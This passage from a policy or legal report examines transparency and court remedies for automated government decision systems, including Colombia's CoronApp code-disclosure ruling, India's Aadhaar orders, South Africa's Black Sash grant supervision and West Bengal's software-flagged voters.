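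On 6 August 2020 Juan Carlos Upegui, a researcher at a human rights organisation, asked the National Digital Agency for the app's code and a log of every change to it, or a copy of each version if the agency kept no log. He did not ask for anyone's data. He later compared the code to the written procedures officials follow when serving the public, which Colombian law already requires public bodies to publish.

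The agency refused in October and again in November. It argued that release would endanger users' data, that the app was unfinished because programmers kept changing it, and that the National Institute of Health owned the copyright. It also mentioned the public health measures against the virus.

Upegui filed a *tutela* and lost twice in early 2021. The first judge thought such a technical matter called for caution. The appeal tribunal consulted its own computer staff, who said the code contained no personal data but readers might find unfixed security flaws in it. The tribunal ruled that this risk and the copyright justified refusal. The Constitutional Court took up the case in June 2021 and decided it on 26 February 2025, four and a half years after the request.

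### The harm test

Colombia's transparency law of 2014 treats information held by the state as open unless the agency can justify keeping it secret. The agency has to show that:

1. secrecy serves a legitimate aim;
2. the law lists that ground as an exception;
3. disclosure would cause a present, probable and specific harm;
4. the harm is greater than the public interest in the information.

The judges accepted that the agency's aims were legitimate, but held that it had violated Upegui's right simply by never saying which legal exception it was using. They still examined its reasons because the court had not ruled on the question before.

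The copyright argument failed because the law does not list copyright as a ground for refusing disclosure. The law protects trade secrets, but the judges held that copyright is distinct from them, and a public body owned the rights. The Android version was also adapted from an open-source program whose licence requires anyone who adapts it to share the result. The public health argument failed because that exception applies only when another law expressly forbids disclosure, and none did.

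The remaining issue was personal data. The judges found no present harm, because users' data should be stored in separate, encrypted databases that a reader of the code cannot open. Criminals could already make a fake copy of the app, without the code, to trick people into entering their details. The agency itself had told the court in 2022 that it was possible to publish the code and keep the data safe. It described no circumstances that made an attack probable, and its fears about unknown attackers were not specific enough. Its promise to publish the finished version did not help its case, because software has no final version and the secrecy would have had no end date.

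The judges also criticised the lower courts for resolving their doubts in the agency's favour, although the law requires the opposite. That rule is useful guidance for a judge who can't follow the technical evidence. The Constitutional Court asked universities and civil society groups to explain the evidence, but still left the burden of proof on the agency.

The court accepted that publishing all of a program's code can sometimes endanger national security or expose a company's trade secrets. In those cases, its principle of maximum disclosure requires the agency to choose the option that reveals the most to outsiders without doing disproportionate harm. The agency could delete passwords from the code, make the requester promise not to sell it, or let an independent auditor read it and publish a plain explanation. If one part has to stay secret, the agency should still release the rest.

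The court gave the health ministry, which had taken over the app, fifteen working days to hand over the code of the Android and iPhone versions with their full history. The ministry also had to say whether any current app still used the code. Nothing published since appears to show whether Upegui received the code. By the time of the ruling, the government had retired both CoronApp and its successor, so the code could no longer help anyone decide whether to trust the app with their data.

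### Publishing before anyone asks

The court calls the duty to answer requests passive transparency. Active transparency means publishing information regularly without waiting for a request. This matters because people can't ask about a system they have never heard of. The court cited a count of at least 111 automated decision systems that Colombian public bodies were piloting or using. It gave New York as an example of a city with a public register, which lists each tool's name, its purpose and broadly how it works.

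The ruling also ordered the National Digital Agency and two public watchdogs to write minimum standards for the whole state. The watchdogs, the Procuraduría General de la Nación and the Defensoría del Pueblo, issued them on 30 September 2025 as *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (2025). The directive covers public bodies at every level and private companies that provide public services. One of its aims is to settle when a body must study a system's impact on rights before launching it.

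The directive defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces human judgement, but excludes systems for transactions, payments and administrative planning. An agency could try to claim this exclusion for the machine in a ration shop, since that machine records a transaction. The better reading is that a machine that denies someone food has replaced a human judgement, even if it also records a transaction.

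According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the directive lets a public body answer a request for code with either the code or an explanation of it. If that is right, an agency could always choose the explanation and never have to prove harm. A directive can't override the 2014 law, though, so a requester who gets only an explanation should still be able to insist on the harm test. Congress could settle this by statute, but a general AI bill was still pending in March 2026, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.

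### What code can and can't show

Code is most informative when a system applies fixed rules. A few lines of code from the South African bank check would presumably have shown any lawyer that it ignored where the money came from. But the code would not have shown that the unemployment records were out of date, because a correct program can still search an old list.

The source code may also omit the most important number, the score needed for a match. In name-matching software like Telangana's, programmers often store this score in a separate settings file so that they can change it without rewriting the program. A requester who asks only for "the source code" might not get it.

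Reading the code reveals much less when the system is a trained model. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions fit past cases. Two agencies could run identical code with different weights and reach opposite conclusions about the same person. PRiSMA, for example, a Colombian tool that was not part of the CoronApp case, used police and prosecution records on six million people to predict whether a suspect would reoffend. It was meant to help prosecutors decide whether to request pretrial detention. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that the prosecutor general's office suspended it because of a high risk of bias. An outsider could not have detected such bias from the code alone, and would have needed the weights or a way to run the model, plus its results for different groups of people.

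Logs show what officials did with a system. In April 2022 a judge in Buenos Aires suspended the city's facial recognition network, which was supposed to look only for people on a list of some tens of thousands of fugitives. Records of the city's requests to the national identity registry showed that it had asked for the biometric data of millions of people. The software may have worked as intended, so its code would not have revealed these requests.

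### What to ask for

The table lists the most useful documents for each kind of system.

| Kind of system | Ask for | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and database checks | Code and settings; the legal rule behind each step; the source and age of each record | Whether the software applies the law, and whether its data are out of date |
| Fingerprint or face matching | The match threshold; failures per person, by age and type of work; machine logs; records of the fallback | Who goes without, and why |
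| Matching records by name | The details compared; the score needed for a match; a random sample of matches that someone has checked by hand | How often the software confuses strangers |
| Trained scoring model | Weights, or a way to run the model; the training data and what the model predicts; test results by group; logs of scores and decisions | Whom it misjudges, and whether officials simply follow it |

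Some documents are worth requesting for any system. The first four items here follow the kinds of information that the Colombian court collected from studies of transparency:

- who designed the system, and for what purpose;
- what officials do while it runs, and who monitors it;
- which data it uses, how the agency collects them and how long it keeps them;
- the errors the agency knows about, and how it corrects them;
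- every version, with the dates when it was in use;
- the impact assessment and the contract with the supplier.

The date of the disclosed code matters because a system can change after it makes a decision. Fundación Karisma's *Análisis de la aplicación CoronApp*, a technical study by a Colombian digital rights group, found that new versions of the app came out every three or four days with no record of what had changed. If a welfare system changed that often, a person refused benefits in March would learn little about that decision from the code running in June.

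A request should list each item separately, so that a good reason for withholding one does not block the others. It should also name a substitute for anything the agency may not have, as Upegui did with the log of changes. If a requester can get only one thing, it should usually be an independently checked sample of the system's decisions rather than the code, because the sample shows how often the system is wrong, whatever the cause.

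### The case for secrecy

The agency's strongest argument in the CoronApp case came from the appeal tribunal's computer staff, who said that readers of the code might find unfixed flaws. The Constitutional Court answered that flaws come from bad programming, and that outside readers can help find them. There is some evidence that outside readers help. Karisma sent its findings on CoronApp to the government before publishing them, and the government made several changes. The court also cited a European Union study in which 25 of 27 national contact-tracing apps had open code. But a government that knows of a serious flaw has a fair reason to delay publishing the code until it fixes the flaw, as long as it sets a date.

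India's Supreme Court was far more deferential in *Sunil Ahya v Election Commission of India* (2023), where it dismissed a request for an independent audit of the code in electronic voting machines. The petitioner had no evidence that the commission was failing in its duty. At the hearing the chief justice, D.Y. Chandrachud, who had dissented in the Aadhaar case, worried that publishing the code would help hackers. More caution makes sense for voting machines, since they do not make decisions about individuals and an attack on them could change an election. Still, an auditor can read code without publishing it. The Colombian court required the agency to prove that disclosure was dangerous, while the Indian court required the petitioner to have evidence of a fault before it would allow an audit.

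Protecting personal data is a good reason to withhold databases but rarely a reason to withhold code. Trained models are a harder case because an attacker can sometimes recover details about people in the training data from the weights. The Colombian court did not have to consider this. An agency with such a model could let auditors run it on the agency's computers instead of giving them a copy.

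Officials also worry that people who know how a system works will game it by changing their behaviour to get the result they want. The court replied that a robust system can withstand this, and that openness can encourage good conduct. For example, if people know that paying taxes on time improves a credit score, more of them will pay on time.

The reply works well for eligibility rules, which are already public in law, but less well for software that picks cases for inspection. If a fraud unit announced that it inspects only shops with 20 or more suspicious sales, dishonest shopkeepers would keep theirs to 19. The agency could reasonably disclose the exact threshold only to an auditor, while publishing the types of data it uses and how often its flags are wrong.

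### When the supplier holds the code

Trade secrets obstruct disclosure most when an agency buys its software. A private company, Posidex Technologies, supplied Telangana's system for matching families to property records. Amnesty International reports that when journalists and researchers requested the code and data under India's Right to Information Act, the authority answered that the company "had rights" over them. The act protects trade secrets only if disclosure would harm a company's competitive position and the larger public interest does not justify it. The authority considered neither condition, so its refusal looks weak under both Indian law and the Colombian standard.

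The requests did reveal how the state had structured its data, and Amnesty used this to plan an audit in 2023. The Telangana system depends on EntityMatch, a general matching product from Posidex. The researchers intended to buy access, submit invented records and see which ones the product treated as the same person. An auditor could use this method to test, for example, whether EntityMatch would repeat the mistake that led to Bismillah Bee losing her card.

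The price was too high, and the researchers might also have had to sign a confidentiality agreement that could have kept them from publishing their findings. They gave up after a year. Amnesty wrote to Posidex about its concerns before publishing its account and got no answer.

A completed audit could have measured how often EntityMatch mistakes one person for another at a given threshold, but only the state or the company could say which threshold Telangana used. Amnesty observes that outside audits have almost always depended on the agency having built or owned the software. When officials sign a contract, then, they may in practice be deciding whether anyone can inspect the system, long before a judge sees the case.

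The Colombian court suggested that agencies use their contracts to require suppliers to open parts of their software to outsiders, on condition that the outsiders do not use those parts commercially or pass them on. The court also described Canada's rules, which let a supplier keep its code from the public but require that the government be able to inspect and audit it. Under these rules, the government must also explain the system to the people it affects. A useful contract would also give auditors free test access and the right to publish their results.

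An agency that has already signed a contract without such terms can still disclose a lot. Telangana's officials could publish how many cards they cancelled because of a match, the score they required and the results of every recheck. Those are the state's own decisions and records, so Posidex would find it hard to claim them as trade secrets.

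## What courts order, and whether governments comply

When judges find an automated decision system unlawful, their order affects many people who never went to court. Stopping a payment system can leave families without money the next month. Restoring one claimant's ration card is quick and safe, but the software continues to reject other claimants. Governments sometimes ignore an order, or follow its wording but launch much the same system again.

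### Six kinds of order

| Order | What it does | Cost to the state | Cost to the people affected | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | States that a rule or practice is unlawful | Little, until officials act on it | They wait for the government to act | The government accepts the ruling and knows what to change |
| Suspension of the system | Halts it, often by interim order | Delay and a backlog | Current users may lose a service | Few people depend on the system yet, or the old route still works |
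| Reading in | Adds words to a rule | More claims to process and pay | Little, if staff learn of the change | A few words would cure the fault |
| Individual relief | Gives the claimant the benefit, job or document | Very little | Everyone else must sue | Someone faces urgent harm, or the mistake is unusual |
| Mass recheck | Makes the agency redo many past decisions | Staff time and any payments owed | More waiting, unless benefits resume first | One fault caused many refusals |
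| Supervisory order | Makes the government report on a plan and its progress | Officials' time and some freedom to change course | Slow results | Repairs will take months, and an organisation can keep watch |

Judges often combine these. Twala's 2025 judgment on the South African grant, for instance, joined declarations and reading in with orders to file plans.

South African judges also use "suspend" in nearly the opposite sense. They may declare a rule or contract invalid and then suspend the declaration, which lets the unlawful arrangement continue for a fixed time while the government replaces it. People who use the system remain under the unlawful arrangement for longer, but suspending the system itself would risk hurting them.

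In Kenya, a court order that halted a new ID system after the old one had closed harmed some of the people it was meant to protect. In August 2024 the government's lawyers told the High Court that the pause on Maisha Namba was adding to a backlog of about 1.2 million people waiting for identity cards. A senior official said that some were losing job opportunities, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID delivery back on*. The pause can't have caused most of that backlog, because at the 10,000 applications a day reported earlier that year, eighteen days would add about 180,000 people.

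Individual relief, by contrast, is too slow when a decision affects many people. Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards, and if only a tenth of those families had sued, a court deciding 100 cases every working day would have needed more than seven years. A judge can avoid this delay by using a single case to order wider relief. In the Garissa ruling on Kenyan Somalis whom officials had registered as refugees, the court ordered the government to issue nationality documents to the applicants (Human Rights Watch 2025) and to remove everyone else's wrong entries from the refugee databases.

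A mass recheck covers everyone only if the agency works through its own list. Telangana's officials seem to have waited for families to apply instead, and most of the cancelled cards were still unreviewed in July 2022. An order to restore the cards before the recheck would have given officials a reason to finish it quickly.

### India's orders that Aadhaar stay voluntary

India's Supreme Court issued its first interim order on Aadhaar on 23 September 2013, two and a half years before Parliament passed a statute for it. Two judges ordered that "no person should suffer for not getting the Aadhaar card", even where an official circular had made it compulsory. Justice Chandrachud's 2018 dissent describes this order and later ones.

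In March 2014 the court told all authorities to change their forms at once so that nobody needed an Aadhaar number to get a service. A year later, the judges heard that some officials still required the number. They declined to examine specific cases and said they expected the central and state governments to obey. In August 2015 they ordered the government to announce in the press and on radio and television that enrolment was voluntary, and limited the use of the number to food rations and cooking fuel. That October, five judges added four more programmes, including pensions and guaranteed rural employment, but repeated that nobody could make Aadhaar compulsory until the court finally decided the case.

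After the Aadhaar Act came into force in 2016, the government began issuing notifications that required an Aadhaar number for many services. It argued that the Act freed it from the court's interim orders, which had dealt with a scheme based only on executive instructions. Chandrachud called this a "brazen disregard" of the court. He reasoned that nothing in the Act overrode the orders, and that if the government thought they were out of date, it should have asked the judges to change them.

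The majority found no breach. But Chandrachud's reading fits the October 2015 order better, because the order was to last until the court decided the case, and Parliament's vote did not decide it. The government's defence also does not explain why officials were demanding Aadhaar in 2015, when no statute existed.

The orders could be enforced only through a new complaint. None of those that Chandrachud quotes required the government to report which services demanded the number, so the judges learned of breaches only when petitioners told them. The cases listed at the front of the judgment include seven contempt petitions, which accuse someone of disobeying a court and can lead to punishment. The oldest dates from 2014, and several were still pending in 2018.

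An interim order is supposed to keep the final decision open, but by 2018 so many people depended on Aadhaar that striking it down would have been much harder than in 2013. Many people would have enrolled anyway, because the court allowed voluntary use for some benefits, but services that wrongly demanded an Aadhaar number added to the pressure to uphold the scheme.

### Kenya's halts and relaunches

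Kenya's judges wrote a more precise interim order. In April 2019 they let the government keep collecting data for its national register, Huduma Namba, but barred it from making registration compulsory, setting a deadline, requiring registration for services, collecting DNA or GPS data, or sharing the data with other bodies. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nubian Rights Forum et al. v. the Honourable Attorney General of Kenya* lists these limits. The Initiative is on the legal team of the Nubian group that sued, so this is one side's account. The government later said 36 million people had registered. The limits may have reduced the pressure to register, but the state already held the data when the final ruling came.

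In that January 2020 ruling, the High Court let the project continue once proper rules were in place. The Nubian group had asked for a task force of experts and civil society organisations to design the system and its rules, but the judges declined, and the group appealed partly on that ground. As a result, nobody was responsible for checking whether the government met the condition. The government published rules that October, which the Initiative says contradicted the judgment, and only a new lawsuit stopped the card a year later.

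Much the same happened with Maisha Namba, which judges halted and then released twice in nine months.

Unlike the Indian officials who kept demanding Aadhaar, the Kenyan government mostly obeyed the wording of these orders. It stopped when judges told it to and restarted after they lifted the halt. But each order covered only one stage of one scheme, so the government could treat the next card or campaign as something new. Challengers then had to find a lawyer, file papers and persuade another judge, while officials only had to announce the launch.

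### South Africa's Black Sash orders

South Africa's litigation over grant payments is the best record of a court supervising a government for years. It concerned the contract to pay grants, not who qualified for them. The South African Social Security Agency, which also runs the distress grant, had hired a private company, Cash Paymaster Services, to pay social grants for five years from 2012. The judges later found the tender unlawful. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Black Sash Trust and Another v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2026), the agency had not properly checked the company's claims about black economic empowerment, and its notice on biometric verification was so unclear that only one bidder was left in the second stage.

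In 2014 the court declared the contract invalid but suspended the declaration so that people would still get their grants. It ordered the agency to run a new tender and report on its progress. In November 2015 the agency told the court that it would not award the tender and would pay the grants itself by the end of March 2017. The court accepted this assurance and ended its supervision.

*Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2017), a judgment of the Constitutional Court of South Africa, records that within months of the assurance, by April 2016, the project manager knew the agency would miss the date. Lawyers advised the agency several times to tell the court, but it did so only on 28 February 2017, a month before the contract ended. The next day, on the minister's instructions, it tried to withdraw its application. Black Sash, the organisation that later sued over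 the distress grant, brought its own case. The court heard it on 15 March and ruled two days later, two weeks before payments would have stopped.

They extended the contract by twelve months on the same terms and resumed supervision, this time with more detailed duties:

- The minister and the agency had to file sworn reports every three months, giving each step, its date, any date missed and how they would make up for it.
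- They had to tell the court immediately of any important change, and explain it.
- The Auditor-General, who audits public bodies, and experts appointed by the court had to evaluate the work and file sworn reports of their own.
- The company had to account for its profit and could use recipients' personal data only for approved purposes.

The experts made the biggest difference, because the judges no longer had to rely on the agency's version of events. In their first report, in September, the experts found that the agency had repeatedly failed to hand over information on time and had no visible plan for the company's exit, according to GroundUp's *SASSA's failures make smooth grant handover impossible, warn experts* (2017). In November the court ordered the agency to give the experts what they asked for on time, or explain within three working days why it could not. It also demanded monthly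 progress reports, a plan stating who would do what by when, and a contingency plan by 8 December.

The experts also gave advice that judges could hardly have worked out themselves. They recommended paying grants directly into recipients' bank accounts, at a fraction of the cost of cash pay points, since 79% of about 16 million monthly transactions already went through the national payment system. They also saw "no justifiable need" for the agency to use biometrics to check that recipients were still alive. Asking whether an automated check is needed can save more trouble than making it more accurate.

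Even this supervision nearly failed. In February 2018 the agency asked the Constitutional Court of South Africa to extend the contract by six months for people paid in cash. At the hearing its lawyer said that no contingency plan existed, and three days later the agency filed one. In *South African Social Security Agency and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2018), the judges concluded that the agency had wanted to force them into an extension. They called its explanation "utterly inadequate" and said that several factors favoured refusal, but they extended the contract because about 2.8 million people would otherwise have gone unpaid.

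The handover then went ahead, though not smoothly. In May 2018 the experts reported that the plan for cash recipients was still unclear and that the minister had suspended the tender for a new company to pay them, according to OFM's *Sassa's cash payments plan not yet clear* (2018). The existing company's role ended on 1 October, when the Post Office took over, TechCentral reports. In their October report, summarised in News24's *Sassa makes concerted effort to transfer beneficiaries but still faces challenges* (2018), the experts counted 6.7 million recipients approved for payment through the Post Office's bank. Cash was arriving late at some branches, and about 100,000 people still needed new cards.

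Supervision therefore helped prevent a nationwide stop in payments and ended the unlawful contract, four and a half years after the court had declared it invalid. It was less successful at recovering money. In April 2026 the court ordered the company to refund R81.3 million in profit, on a claim pursued by the campaign group Freedom Under Law (2026). But the company is in liquidation with undisputed assets of about R51 million, and the agency already had claims of more than R700 million against it. If the tax authority's claims succeed, they will be paid first, and the agency may get nothing.

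A retired judge found that the minister, Bathabile Dlamini, had appointed people to lead teams that reported directly to her, and had left this out of a sworn statement because she feared being held personally liable. In *Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2018), the Constitutional Court of South Africa ordered Dlamini to pay 20% of the campaigners' legal costs and asked prosecutors to consider a perjury charge. A magistrate convicted her of perjury in 2022.

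### The dispute over the courts' role

Governments argue that judges have neither the knowledge nor the mandate to direct budgets and software. Judges have acknowledged this concern too. Justice Froneman, who wrote the 2017 Black Sash ruling, admitted that its order "pushes at its limits" and suited only exceptional circumstances.

The South African judges dealt with their lack of knowledge sensibly. When the Post Office told them in 2017 that it could soon take over the payments, they said they were in no position to assess the claim. They also refused to cap the price of any new contract in advance. They asked the agency for a plan and asked experts to evaluate it. India's judges had a weaker basis for their decision in October 2015, when they chose programme by programme where officials could use Aadhaar and explained only that the additions would not dilute the earlier order. The Kenyan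 halts show how easily a judge can misjudge the practical effect of stopping a system. The argument that judges know too little is therefore a good reason for them to be careful with suspensions, but it does not justify failing to ask for a report.

Dlamini argued that a court has no mandate to hold a minister to account by making her pay costs. The judges answered that they were deciding how an official's conduct had affected people's rights and the litigation, not her political accountability. That reasoning seems right when an official has made a false sworn statement, but it would not justify a court in setting the size of a grant.

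Judicial restraint can also leave people unprotected. Another South African case concerned companies that deducted payments for loans, funeral cover and airtime from people's grants. TechCentral reports that one pensioner, Patricia Saptoe, lost R90 of a R1,270 grant in one month through 18 deductions of R5 that she had not agreed to. Black Sash and six recipients asked the courts to order the minister to make protective regulations. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Appeal suggested that the government consider legislation, which the minister did not oppose. This respected the minister's role, but the suggestion had no deadline and nobody could enforce it.

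Campaigners hold that without court supervision, a right goes unenforced. A lawyer for Black Sash said the court and its experts had played an "essential role", according to CALS, the legal centre that represented the organisation. The events of 2015 to 2017 support this view. The agency filed reports under supervision, but after the judges ended it, officials kept quiet for ten months about a failure that threatened millions of people. India's orders, which required no reports, were obeyed no better. But the agency was still late in 2018 despite supervision, which also took a great deal of work. By then the 2012 tender had led to at least five cases in the Constitutional Court alone, and no top court could hear that many about every faulty database.

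Supervision also works best when failure is easy to see. Everyone would have noticed if millions of grants had not arrived, but wrongful refusals by software attract far less notice. A court that supervises an automated check therefore needs data on how often the check wrongly excludes eligible people, or it will learn little from the reports.

Other critics worry that when a court upholds a system on conditions, the government gains approval immediately but may never meet the conditions. Some of the strongest evidence comes from India, where the majority in the Aadhaar case relied on the government's assurance about failed scans, yet the later face check for mothers' and children's food gives workers no way to override a failure. Kenya's 2020 conditional ruling is a more mixed case because it also helped challengers. The judge who stopped the Huduma card in 2021 relied partly on it.

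In South Africa, suspending the declaration let an unlawful contract run for its full five years and then another eighteen months. By March 2017 the judges had no better choice, because nobody else could pay the grants. The Aadhaar judges did have a better choice, because a condition is much stronger when the government must meet it before getting what it wants. They could have allowed the fingerprint check but barred shops from turning away any listed household until the government had proved that its fallback worked.

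### Writing an order that can be enforced

The three records suggest five features of an order that a government will find hard to evade.

Compliance is easier to check when a court orders a specific change. The instruction that "no person should suffer" gave officials no particular task. In September 2016, two Indian judges told the information technology ministry to stop requiring an Aadhaar number on the national scholarship website, and anyone could open the page to check whether the ministry had complied.

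The Garissa court set a 60-day deadline, but Kenya's 2020 condition had no deadline and no procedure for deciding when the government had met it.

An order should name a post and require whoever holds it to confirm the reports under oath, mainly so that someone is accountable. The South African agency had several permanent and acting heads between May 2016 and March 2017, and it told the court that these changes had complicated matters. In August 2018 the judges refused to make the agency's acting head pay legal costs, because delay and a poor explanation did not amount to bad faith or gross negligence.

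The South African judges required one consolidated set of monthly payment figures to be filed with the court. The court's experts could ask for the documents behind the agency's reports in order to check them.

The parties should be able to return to the same judges without starting a new case, which Kenya's challengers repeatedly had to do. Officials should also have to report problems at once.

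The 2018 extension points to one more need. The judges' only real threat was to let the contract end, which would have hurt 2.8 million recipients and hardly troubled the agency. Officials who know this can miss a deadline and expect more time. The order should therefore state what happens automatically if they fail, and the consequence should fall on the agency. For a ration system like India's, an order might read:

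> From 1 March 2027, no shop may refuse grain to a household on the ration list because a fingerprint, face or phone code check has failed. By the tenth of each month, the state's food commissioner must file a sworn report stating, for each district, how many households failed a check and how many of them received grain. Every three months, the state's auditor must visit 400 households chosen at random from the ration list and file the results. If a report is more than seven days late, or the auditor finds that shops refused more than 2% of the households visited, shops must supply every listed household without any check until the court orders otherwise. Any party, or any organisation of cardholders, may return to this court on seven days' notice.

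The auditor draws the sample from the ration list because the machines' records miss some failed visits. The shopkeeper would still write down each sale.

The fourth paragraph could let some impostors collect grain, and a government would object to that. But officials could restore the checks by filing the late report or repairing the fallback, and the judges could lift the paragraph early if the random visits found widespread fraud. The judges would decide only who bears the loss while the government is late, without having to write software or set a budget.

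## A test of scale: West Bengal's flagged voters

The clearest test of whether courts can handle millions of machine-flagged cases concerns voting. In December 2025 the Election Commission of India, the independent body that runs the country's elections, used new software to check the voter list of West Bengal, a state with about 76 million voters. The software flagged more than 13 million of them. The Supreme Court of India tried to get these people fair decisions before the state election due in April, and about 700 judges ended up reviewing the files.

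Mistakes about voting are harder to repair than mistakes about welfare, because an agency can pay a missed grant later but nobody can vote after the count. Otherwise the West Bengal case resembles Telangana's ration card cancellations. In both, software compared names across old records and officials had to decide what the mismatches meant.

### Matching voters to a list from 2002

The Commission called the exercise a special intensive revision. Officials normally correct the existing list, but in an intensive revision every voter has to return a form to stay on it. Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the ECI’s Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls* lists the Commission's reasons, including migration, unreported deaths and foreigners on the list. The revision began in Bihar in June 2025, and the Commission extended it to West Bengal and eleven other states and territories that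 October.

Voters in West Bengal could avoid producing documents by linking themselves, through their own entry or a relative's, to the 2002 list, the last one officials had checked this thoroughly. The Reporters' Collective, which had earlier investigated Telangana's software, used internal records and interviews to reconstruct how the Commission tested those links. The Commission digitised the old paper lists, most of which were in Bengali. Software then translated the entries into English and compared them with what voters had written on the new forms.

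Each step could create a mismatch. A senior election official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody knew whether the digitised lists were 95% accurate or 60%. If the software misread one entry in twenty and every misreading raised a flag, 3.8 million of the 76 million voters would be wrongly flagged. Translation added more false flags. Many people from the Oraon community spell their surname Xalxo in English, but the software rendered the Bengali spelling as Khalkho and treated the two as different names.

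At first only the roughly 3.2 million voters with no link to the old list had to prove their eligibility. In December the Commission ran the matching software on voters with a link, looking for what it called "logical discrepancies". The rules below come from the Collective's reporting and the Supreme Court of India's 19 January order in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India & Ors* (2026). The spellings in the first row are real examples, and the other explanations are illustrations.

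| What the software flagged | How a genuine voter could trigger it |
|---|---|
| A parent's name that differs from the old list | "Mohammed" has become "Md", or the software respelled the name |
| An age gap with a parent of under 15 or over 50 years | A teenage mother, an elderly father or a mistyped age |
| A grandparent less than 40 years older | Two generations who had children at 19 |
| More than six voters linked to one person | A large family in which grandchildren used the same link |
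| A name that does not fit the voter's recorded sex | A name that both men and women use |

The Collective reported an upper limit of 45 years for the age gap, so the rule may have changed along the way. The number of flagged voters certainly changed. The software flagged 13.1 million in mid-December and, according to press reports, 9.5 million by 2 January. The order of 19 January gives about 13.6 million, although news reports often said 12.5 million. The voters were largely the same people throughout, but the Commission kept adjusting the software, and the instructions on which small errors officials could overlook also changed.

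### The Commission's defence

The Commission told the Supreme Court that software did not generate notices automatically and that registration officers, who are legally responsible for each constituency's list, signed them "after application of mind". Two of these officers told the Collective that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 printed notices a day. If four people shared 4,000 notices over eight hours, each notice would get about 29 seconds. A senior official conceded that whether this counted as applying one's mind was "a question of degree".

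The Collective did not name the officers, but the court's figures make their account believable. About 14 million notices across the state's 294 constituencies is roughly 47,600 per constituency, or 3,400 a day if officers had two weeks to sign them. Officials were also afraid to dismiss a flag. One booth officer had given a notice to every flagged voter, even when a name differed by one syllable, because dismissing the flag wasn't worth the risk. Accepting the software's result was the easy choice in Telangana too.

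The Commission had stronger arguments. Officials had updated the list for more than twenty years without compiling a new one, so it would contain people who had died or moved. The Commission also said the state government had failed to supply enough qualified officers. Finally, a flag followed by a proper hearing is not a refusal. This argument depends on the hearings, however, and by 24 January officials had completed only about a fifth of them. Hearing the nearly 12 million remaining voters in the three weeks left would have required almost 2,000 hearings a day in each constituency.

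Only months earlier, during the Bihar revision, the Commission had told the Supreme Court that a program for finding duplicate voters varied in accuracy and that many suspected duplicates were not duplicates. It then adopted the matching software in the next phase without publishing any test of it.

The flags were concentrated in Malda and Murshidabad, Muslim-majority districts on the border with Bangladesh, where few voters had lacked a link to the old list. Critics saw this as targeting. Common Muslim names like Mohammed and Sheikh have several English forms and abbreviations, so the spelling rule could have produced part of the pattern unintentionally, with the same effect on voters.

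### From village notice boards to 700 judges

The Supreme Court first tried to make the existing process fairer. On 19 January it told officials to display the names of flagged voters at village council offices, sub-district offices and city ward offices. Voters could hand in their papers locally, in person or through a representative, and officials had to be ready to hear them on the same visit. People who had not yet responded got ten more days. Voters could also use the admission card for the Class 10 school examination. The card shows their date of birth, and people have it even if they failed the exam.

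The judges didn't change the flagging rules, though their order lists several of them. Justice Joymalya Bagchi questioned the 15-year limit at the hearing because child marriage still happens in India, Northeast Herald reports. The order also didn't require the displayed lists to state why the software had flagged each person. The state's lawyer, Shyam Divan, argued on 4 February that a flag must come with a reason, according to the Supreme Court Observer.

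Divan told the court on 9 February that minor spelling differences caused more than half of the discrepancies. Chief Justice Surya Kant asked whether that meant 7 million people, according to Live Law's *West Bengal SIR* (2026). The Supreme Court of India's order that day was about staffing. It told 8,505 state officers to report for duty by five o'clock the next afternoon and gave officials at least another week. It also confirmed that only registration officers could decide cases, while the Commission's observers could only assist. Officers had to consider a voter's papers even if the voter missed the hearing. Live Law reports that a week later the court refused to hear a petition against the discrepancy category itself, and that the chief justice cited the limits on cases that people may bring directly to the Supreme Court.

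By 20 February the work had stalled. The state was supposed to supply senior officers to decide the cases, but the two sides disagreed about the rank of those it had sent. The Supreme Court of India said it could hardly settle that dispute and, with both sides' agreement, assigned the undecided cases to serving and retired district judges. It used Article 142 of the constitution, which lets it make any order needed for complete justice, to give the judges' directions the same force as its own. It expected the judges to finish in "a week/ten days".

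Two days later the chief justice of the Calcutta High Court, who had to find the judges, wrote that 250 of them faced about 5 million cases. Even if each judge decided 250 cases a day, they would need 80 days. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Modifies Its Order In West Bengal SIR Matter* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's response of 24 February, which let him add more junior judges with at least three years' experience and borrow others from the neighbouring states of Odisha and Jharkhand. The court restricted the evidence to documents voters had submitted by 14 February. It allowed the Commission to publish the list on 28 February and add cleared voters later. The Wire reports that the published list marked 6,006,675 people as undecided, and that none of them could vote until a judge had cleared them.

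The next order, of 10 March, records that more than 500 judges from West Bengal and 200 from the other two states were working "day and night", including Sundays, and had decided 1,016,000 cases. Because the Commission's web portal had been disrupting the work, the Supreme Court of India told the Commission to create logins promptly and not to add any compulsory step to the portal without the Calcutta chief justice's approval. Since no executive official could review a judge's decision, retired High Court judges would sit as appeal tribunals.

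### About two minutes a case

The time available for each case is the total working minutes, across all deciders and days, divided by the number of cases. The planned 250 cases a day allowed just under two minutes each in an eight-hour day.

The judges worked at about that speed. The High Court cancelled their leave from 23 February (Das, 2026, *Calcutta High Court Cancels Judicial Officers' Leaves To Assist In SIR Process*), and they finished just after midnight on 6 April (Lokmat Times, 2026, *Bengal SIR*). If all 700 had worked eight hours a day for those 43 days, they would have had 14.4 million minutes for 6 million cases, or 2.4 minutes a case. Twelve-hour days would raise this to 3.6 minutes.

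The judges decided cases faster than average toward the end. According to The Hitavada's *SIR in WB*, they had decided 4.7 million cases by 1 April, leaving about 1.3 million for the last six days. Working eight-hour days, 700 judges would have had about a minute and a half for each of those cases.

Officials prepared the files, so a judge may not have needed long for the simple ones. If an examination card gives a date of birth, a judge can clear up an odd age gap in seconds. But two minutes is much too short to confirm who a man's father is when the father's name appears in two scripts and three spellings.

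The table shows how the time depends on the number of flags, again assuming 43 eight-hour days. The last column is based on a modest 15 minutes to read a file and hear the voter.

| Cases | Where the number comes from | Minutes each with 700 judges | Judges needed for 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 million | Discrepancy flags in the January order | 1.1 | 9,900 |
| 9.5 million | Flags reported on 2 January | 1.5 | 6,900 |
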